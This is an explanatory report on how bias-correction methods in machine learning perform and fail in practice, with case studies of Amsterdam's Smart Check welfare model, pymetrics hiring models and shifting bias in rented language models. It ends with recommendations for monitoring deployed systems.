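*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of how correction methods affect each group. It tests eight methods on 44 tasks, using four types of model and five datasets on income, reoffending, credit, bank marketing and health care. The table gives averages for four of the methods on the 32 tasks that divided people by a single attribute. The "favoured" group is the one the uncorrected models tended to favour. The last two columns give the share of people with a truly favourable outcome whom the model selected.

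| Method | Selected: favoured group | Selected: other group | Deserving people selected: favoured group | Deserving people selected: other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighting | 44.6% | 38.5% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 35.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Adjusting decisions to equalise error rates | 46.5% | 39.2% | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| Rebalancing with artificial examples | 46.2% | 39.7% | 66.9% | 68.7% |

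Adversarial training penalises a model if a second model can work out from its predictions which group people belong to. All four methods narrowed the average gaps, and simple reweighting did about as well as more elaborate techniques. But averages can hide large effects. On one task, rebalancing with artificial examples cut the share of deserving people in the favoured group who were selected from 53.9% to 18.2%.

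The best method depends on the measure of fairness. *FairRF* (d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with 26 alternatives. Reweighting combined with logistic regression did best at balancing selection rates against predictive performance. Adjusting the decisions of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, did best at balancing error rates. No method was clearly best on equal opportunity.

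FairRF switches the recorded group of some people in the training data and searches for the random forest settings that best balance accuracy with equal selection rates. Its results differed greatly between datasets and between attributes in the same dataset.

| Data and groups | Accuracy: ordinary forest | Accuracy: FairRF | Gap in selection rates: ordinary forest | Gap in selection rates: FairRF |
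|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, race | 84.1% | 85.5% | 10.2 points | 7.3 points |
| COMPAS, race | 64.9% | 67.1% | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| COMPAS, sex | 64.9% | 66.8% | 17.0 | 8.8 |
| German credit, age | 75.4% | 75.6% | 12.8 | 5.8 |
| Bank marketing, age | 90.2% | 90.1% | 19.6 | 18.3 |
| Medical survey, race | 85.9% | 85.8% | 9.4 | 6.6 |

Accuracy hardly fell anywhere and sometimes rose, perhaps because the search also tuned the forest. On the bank data, simply switching to a support vector machine reduced the gap further, to 12.3 points, but lowered accuracy to 88.9%.

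Other tests also found that accuracy fell only slightly on average. In *BiasGuard* (2025), two established ways of adjusting decisions after training reduced accuracy by 0.63% and 0.21%. The new method reduced it by 0.09% and improved the paper's fairness measure by 31%. Developers of new methods ran most of these comparisons, so the results may overstate the advantage over older methods.

Small differences between methods may also be noise. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) drew repeated samples of 1,000 records from standard datasets, trained a model on each and found that the fairness measures varied widely. In d'Alosio and colleagues' tests on the German credit dataset, the ordinary forest's gap between men and women averaged 6.1 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across 20 random splits. FairRF's average of 4.6 points is not clearly better, and a developer with only one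 split could easily rank the two methods wrongly.

### Equality by making one group worse off

The lender in the earlier example could also reach equal opportunity by refusing reliable borrowers in A, without helping anyone in B. If it keeps the threshold of 0.8 but approves only 300 of A's 500 qualifying applicants, chosen at random, 37.5% of reliable borrowers in each group get a loan.

| Policy | Reliable borrowers approved in A | Reliable borrowers approved in B | Profit if a default loses $2,000 | Profit if a default loses $8,000 |
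|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 62.5% | 37.5% | $490,000 | $70,000 |
| Lower threshold for B | 62.5% | 62.5% | $450,000 | −$450,000 |
| Fewer loans for A | 37.5% | 37.5% | $350,000 | $50,000 |

The lender can satisfy the constraint by approving more people in B or by approving fewer in A, which philosophers call levelling down. Its choice depends on how much a default costs. If a default costs $2,000, the lender will prefer to approve more people in B, but at $8,000 it will prefer to approve fewer in A.

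*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down is harmful because it takes something valuable from one group without giving it to anyone else. This is most obvious in medicine, where making a model miss more cancers in men, so that its error rate matches the one for women, does not help any woman. The paper allows two possible defences: a person might value equality above all else, or levelling down might bring indirect benefits later. For instance, a hospital that has to accept worse results for most of its patients might invest in better data on the rest. That seems a risky incentive, since patients would suffer in the meantime.

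A more practical reply is to change the constraint. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, so that a correction can't reach equality by levelling down. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) applies a similar idea to rankings: no group's level of objections may rise. Such a rule would prevent the lender from giving A fewer loans, even when defaults are expensive. The lender would then have to accept a loss, find a better score or stop lending.

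Protecting every group's starting position also protects any unfair advantage a group already has. If managers used to overrate applicants from group A, correcting those ratings should reduce group A's selection rate.

How often levelling down happens seems to depend on the task. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier studies of image and language models in which corrections made results worse for the better-served groups without helping the others. In their own tests on tabular data, corrections usually shifted selections from the favoured group to the other group. Across all pairings of a method with a single-attribute task, the favoured group's selection rate fell significantly in 52.0% of cases and the other group's rose in 64.1%. Such a shift is unavoidable if an employer has a fixed number of interviews, because every extra place for one group comes from another.

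Chen and colleagues also tried applying a correction only to the disadvantaged group. This raised that group's selection rate without lowering the other's. Compared with the full correction, overall accuracy was similar and the overall selection rate was only about one percentage point higher. The approach may suit a lender that can make a few more loans, but it doesn't help an employer with a fixed number of places. It also treats applicants differently by group, so it invites the same legal objection as separate thresholds.

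### When a correction for one group harms another

Earlier research cited by Chen and colleagues found that reducing bias on one attribute can increase it on others. In an invented example, an employer chooses 160 of 400 applicants and equalises the selection rates for men and women. This correction could make things worse for older applicants or for a subgroup of women.

| | Selected before, of 100 | Selected after, of 100 |
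|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 60 | 60 |
| Older men | 40 | 20 |
| Younger women | 40 | 70 |
| Older women | 20 | 10 |

Men's selection rate falls from 50% to 40% and women's rises from 30% to 40%, so the gap by sex disappears. But the gap between younger and older applicants grows from 20 percentage points to 50, and older women, who already had the lowest selection rate, lose half their places.

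The usual remedy is to correct for combinations of attributes, which reweighting can do if *g* stands for a combination such as "older women". But the weights become unstable in small groups. If a group of 20 has two positive labels and the overall positive rate is 48%, each of those two people gets a weight of 4.8, and one mistaken label can noticeably change what the model learns about the group. Developers also have to decide which combinations to include, and the number grows quickly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands already make 40 combinations.

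### Corrections in a new place

A correction that works on the developer's own test data may fail elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. Some used ordinary training, and others used corrections such as training for the worst-off group or removing information about age, sex and race.

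The corrections worked in Boston. When ordinary models were used to detect an enlarged heart, their false negative rates differed by about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. The best corrected models closed this gap and ranked patients about as accurately overall, but they did worse on some other measures. Among models used to recognise healthy X-rays, those with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, which fits the conflict described in the previous section.

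The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but this was not true of fairness. In five of 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute, the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere.

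For example, another of the study's models, an ordinary one trained at Stanford, wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate there, which left little for a correction to fix. In Boston, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which created a gap of 3.2 points.

Choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston was therefore a poor way to get a model that was fair elsewhere. It worked better to choose the one whose internal representation contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race. This supports the idea that demographic shortcuts learned in one place work poorly in others. Choosing a model this way may be wrong for diseases such as breast cancer, in which sex affects the risk.

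Taturyan and colleagues studied a simpler change, in which only the sizes of the groups differ. If a model selects 80% of group A and 40% of group B, its overall selection rate is 0.8 − 0.4*π*, where *π* is B's share of the population. The gap between the groups stays at 40 percentage points whatever B's share is, but the overall rate falls from 72% where B is a fifth of the population to 48% where B is four fifths.

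They then trained models to predict income from Californian census data and tested them in 11 other states. Both the models trained under a constraint and those corrected afterwards selected fewer people than intended in states with a larger share of white residents. Their own method trains 30 models, each reweighted for a different mix of groups, and combines them to keep the overall rate near a target. It stayed closest to the target in all 11 states. But on another census dataset, it lost more accuracy than the alternatives when the aim was equal selection rates.

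The method can prepare a model for a different mix of groups, but it doesn't protect against new scanners or different illnesses within a group, which probably matter more in hospitals. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers may need to know in advance how the new patients will differ, or collect data on particular groups. They also noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test clinical AI on data from other hospitals. A hospital may therefore buy a corrected model before anyone has tested whether the correction works on its patients.

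## Bias that appeared only after deployment

Amsterdam corrected the bias in its welfare model, Smart Check, and then tried the corrected model on live applications before deciding whether to adopt it. In the trial the model was biased again, but against different people.

### Smart Check before the pilot

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. It wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find mistakes in a larger share of those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

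The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these had the label "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The 15 inputs included the number of addresses on record for an applicant but not gender, nationality or age, and the city tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, because it wanted needless investigations to burden every group equally. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch applicants. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

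The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few developers do, and found the opposite pattern. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among applicants worth investigating, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among the rest, it did the opposite. This removed most of the gap by nationality. But Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting widened the gap in false discovery rates. It also found that full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse by comparison. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

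In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The Municipality of Amsterdam wrote in the algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the municipality's existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The live pilot

In the summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, and a flag could now lead to an investigation.

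| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was hardly any better at its main task, finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias".

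The city gives a more favourable account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, where a project page says that the pilot "yielded positive results based on the chosen evaluation metrics" and attributes the decision to stop to the city council's concerns. This account is hard to reconcile with Groot Wassink's explanation or with the totals that the city gave the journalists. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, but he wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

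### Why did the direction reverse?

Lighthouse Reports could not explain the reversal, but it found that there were probably too many flags because the threshold was too low for a model trained on so many investigation-worthy cases. If the true share of such cases was 7%, the model's threshold score of 0.56 corresponds to a risk of only about 9% after the base-rate correction.

However, the difference in base rates does not explain why the bias changed direction. A group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group who are not investigation-worthy. The rates published for the first model imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the test data were investigation-worthy. Suppose reweighting brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups, and only 7% of each group were investigation-worthy in the pilot.

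| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Not investigation-worthy in the test data | 53% | 40% |
| False positive rate that gives a false positive share of 15% | 28% | 37% |
| False positive share if 93% are not investigation-worthy | 26% | 35% |

If each group's false positive rate had stayed the same, the lower base rate would have brought back the bias against non-Dutch applicants. The pilot showed a bias against Dutch applicants, so something else must have changed.

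Reweighting pushes errors in the direction the pilot found. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated datasets in which 7% to 14% of people had some condition and every label was correct. Reweighting made models predict the condition less often in the group where it was more common. When that group was also a minority, its false negative rate rose by six percentage points, while overall accuracy hardly changed. In Amsterdam, the same effect would mean fewer flags for non-Dutch applicants and more for Dutch ones. But the corrected model had treated the two groups almost equally before the pilot, so reweighting alone cannot explain the reversal. The city also reweighted only by nationality, so this could have affected the gap between men and women only indirectly.

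The applicants may have changed, since the test applications dated from the pandemic and the pilot's came in more than a year later. If the Dutch applicants of 2023 had more assets or more recorded addresses, for instance, the model might have flagged more of them for harmless reasons. Scoring the pilot's applications with the uncorrected model would help check this. If that model also wrongly flagged more Dutch people and women, reweighting would not be the main cause.

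The staff who checked the flags in 2023 may also have judged them differently from the earlier experts. A flag counts as wrong when staff decide the application did not deserve investigation. If the 2023 staff were more willing to clear Dutch applicants and women, the same model would appear to have reversed its bias. This could explain both reversals, and it fits the finding that caseworkers' flags had more often proved wrong for Dutch nationals and women. To test it, the city could have the same reviewers judge flagged applications from both periods without seeing the applicant's name, sex or nationality.

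Chance could also explain at least the gap between men and women. Suppose half of the 1,600 applications came from women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, *z* is 1.4, which is well within the range of chance. If it wrongly flagged 20% of men and 24.4% of women, *z* is 2.1, just over the usual limit of 1.96. The analysis covered eight characteristics, so one borderline result would be weak evidence of a real difference. Chance is less likely to have reversed the gaps by both sex and nationality.

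None of these explanations is established, and several may be true. The data also have limits. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test data, and some results differed slightly from those in its bias report.

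After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals too. Nobody can say whether the model was more biased than the caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city had nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model.

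### Pymetrics: a fair average and unfair jobs

Pymetrics also tried to remove bias from its hiring models before deploying them. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the company's recommendations on 4,197,168 applications that 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from people picked at random from its database. The model therefore learned who resembled those employees, which is only a proxy for who would do the job well. It recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, and the researchers believe that employers usually rejected the rest without looking at them.

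The company said it corrected every model for bias. In a study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers inspected seven of the models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The pooled results also looked acceptable, since the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did this for the 772 positions that had enough Black applicants, counting only the 40% of people who had stated their race. In 136 of these positions (17.6%), the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. After a correction for the number of tests, the gap remained significant in 82 positions (10.6%).

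Those 82 positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most selected group in each of these positions, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward.

#### How pooling hides a gap

In this invented example, two jobs each attract 1,000 applicants.

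| | White applicants | White applicants recommended | Black applicants | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 200 | 160 (80%) | 800 | 480 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 60 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 480 (48%) | 1,000 | 540 (54%) | 1.00 |

The recommendation rates for both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, yet in the pooled figures Black applicants are recommended at a higher rate than white applicants. This happens because most Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, which has a higher recommendation rate for both groups.

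Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in an interview that they found roughly this (Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*). But only 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so large gaps in opposite directions can't have been common. More probably, many positions with small gaps diluted the ones with large gaps.

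Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the problem. Among the broad occupational groups in the study, only architecture and engineering had overall impact ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

#### What the study leaves open

The study does not show where the gaps came from, and Bana says it contains "no causal evidence". She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and a person living near the poverty line may have good reasons to be cautious. She also suspects that the employees who served as examples were not very diverse, but the researchers had no data on them.

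The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they can't say whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well. The study does not report the results of pymetrics' own checks for the 82 positions, so the gaps may already have existed before release. A model can pass a check on one set of players and still produce a gap among the people who apply for the job.

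Among people who applied to four positions in the study, pymetrics' models rejected 10% from all four, a pattern that an audit of any single model would not reveal. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. The study's own comparison, which used the positions' actual rejection rates, also found significantly more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. This happened partly because pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application in that time. Some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for all the jobs they chose, but in a simulation, each of 939 sampled applicants was recommended by at least 52 of 495 models.

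### A different bias under the same model name

Pymetrics built its own models, but many organisations rent a language model from a provider, which can change the model without involving them. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines how such changes affect an audit. The system it studied was experimental, and no investment fund used it.

Each language model read a start-up pitch, along with the founder's name and university, and decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini used 36 names that signalled the founder's sex and origin. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same three countries. This gave 216 founder profiles, and each model run covered every profile 25 times. The study made 248,400 calls to models from five providers in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

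Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later, in a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed. The prompts were identical. The table shows how much each characteristic changed the amount invested, in standard deviations.

| | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
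| Female founder | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| French rather than white American name | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Chinese rather than American university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British rather than American university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of an elite university fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. Facchini tested nine effects, and if nothing had changed between the two Septembers, differences this large across all nine together would arise only about 0.5% of the time. However, each origin had only six names, and once Facchini allowed for differences between names and for the number of tests, none of the nine changes was significant on its own. The overall pattern of bias therefore changed, but it is less certain that the preference for French names disappeared.

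The cause is unknown. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output. The company could also have replaced the model offered under the same name. The 2025 responses did not include a record of which model answered, so Facchini can't distinguish between these explanations.

All the models favoured founders from elite universities in every run of the original pitch. This is not necessarily unfair, since an elite degree might help predict a founder's prospects. But the preference could take a different form in a newer model. With DeepSeek's 2025 model, founders from elite universities were 7 percentage points more likely to get funding, and those who got it received about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With its successor a year later, the gap in funding decisions grew to 33 points while the gap in amounts shrank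 to about €9,000, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement.

Customers may not notice that a provider has switched models. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog but not in the model's responses. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a model, and that no contract guarantees a model will stay the same. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, although its policy promises six. By comparison, New York's bias audits of hiring tools are only yearly.

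### What monitoring needs

Some agencies never look for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF had never audited its own model for bias. Amsterdam did monitor its pilot and found the problem within months. These three cases suggest four things that monitoring should include.

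#### Results for each type of decision

An employer should calculate selection rates for each job, and a lender for each kind of loan. If a system makes two decisions, such as whether to invest and how much, each needs its own comparison. The organisation should also check groups that its correction did not target, as the parents in Amsterdam show. With so many comparisons, a small gap in one month's figures is a reason to collect more data before drawing a conclusion.

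#### Outcomes for people the system did not flag

Amsterdam could calculate false positive shares from flagged applications alone. To find out whose mistakes the model missed, it would also have had to check a random sample of the applications the model passed, not only those that staff found suspicious.

Random checks take time to produce a clear result. Suppose an office checks 100 unflagged applications from each of two groups every three months, and finds four mistakes in group A and eight in group B. The difference could easily be due to chance (*z* = 1.2). If four quarterly checks in a row find the same numbers, the totals are 16 and 32 out of 400, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation (*z* = 2.4).

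In hiring, Bana recommends letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage and seeing how they do. She would repeat this regularly, because the work may change even when the algorithm doesn't. Whoever judges the outcomes should not know what the system recommended.

#### A new test after every change

An organisation can keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun them whenever the model changes. For its own model, changes include retraining, a new threshold or a different way of filling in missing values. For a rented model, Facchini recommends auditing again after any notice of withdrawal or redirection, and recording the prompt and which model answered each request. Since providers don't announce every change, the organisation should also repeat the test on a schedule.

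It should run the test at least twice within a short time to learn how much the results vary on their own. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol favoured elite universities by 0.27 standard deviations in the first half of one run and 0.42 in the second, so a similar difference between two years would be weak evidence of a real change. A fixed test also can't detect a change in the applicants, which may be what happened in Amsterdam and can be detected only in results from real cases.

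#### A rule for stopping

Before launch, the organisation should decide which gap between groups would make it stop using the model, how many cases it needs to measure that gap, and who has the authority to act. Suppose a model wrongly flags 15% of men and 18.3% of women, a relative difference of 22%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, a city needs about 2,000 applications from each sex. Amsterdam's pilot had fewer than 1,600 in total. The rule for stopping should also allow for the false alarms that repeated monthly checks will produce.

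After stopping the pilot, Amsterdam could have kept measuring by letting the model score applications without acting on the scores, as it had before the pilot. No applicant would then have been investigated because of the model. At the pilot's pace, the 12 months de Koning wanted would have added roughly 6,000 applications, enough to detect a gap of that size.

The rule should also specify what will replace the system. If a city sends a random sample of applications through the old process during a pilot, it can compare the results with the system's and avoid going back to something worse. The rule should specify who may reverse the decision and on what evidence, so that a correction isn't dropped as quickly as the British police dropped their higher face-search threshold.
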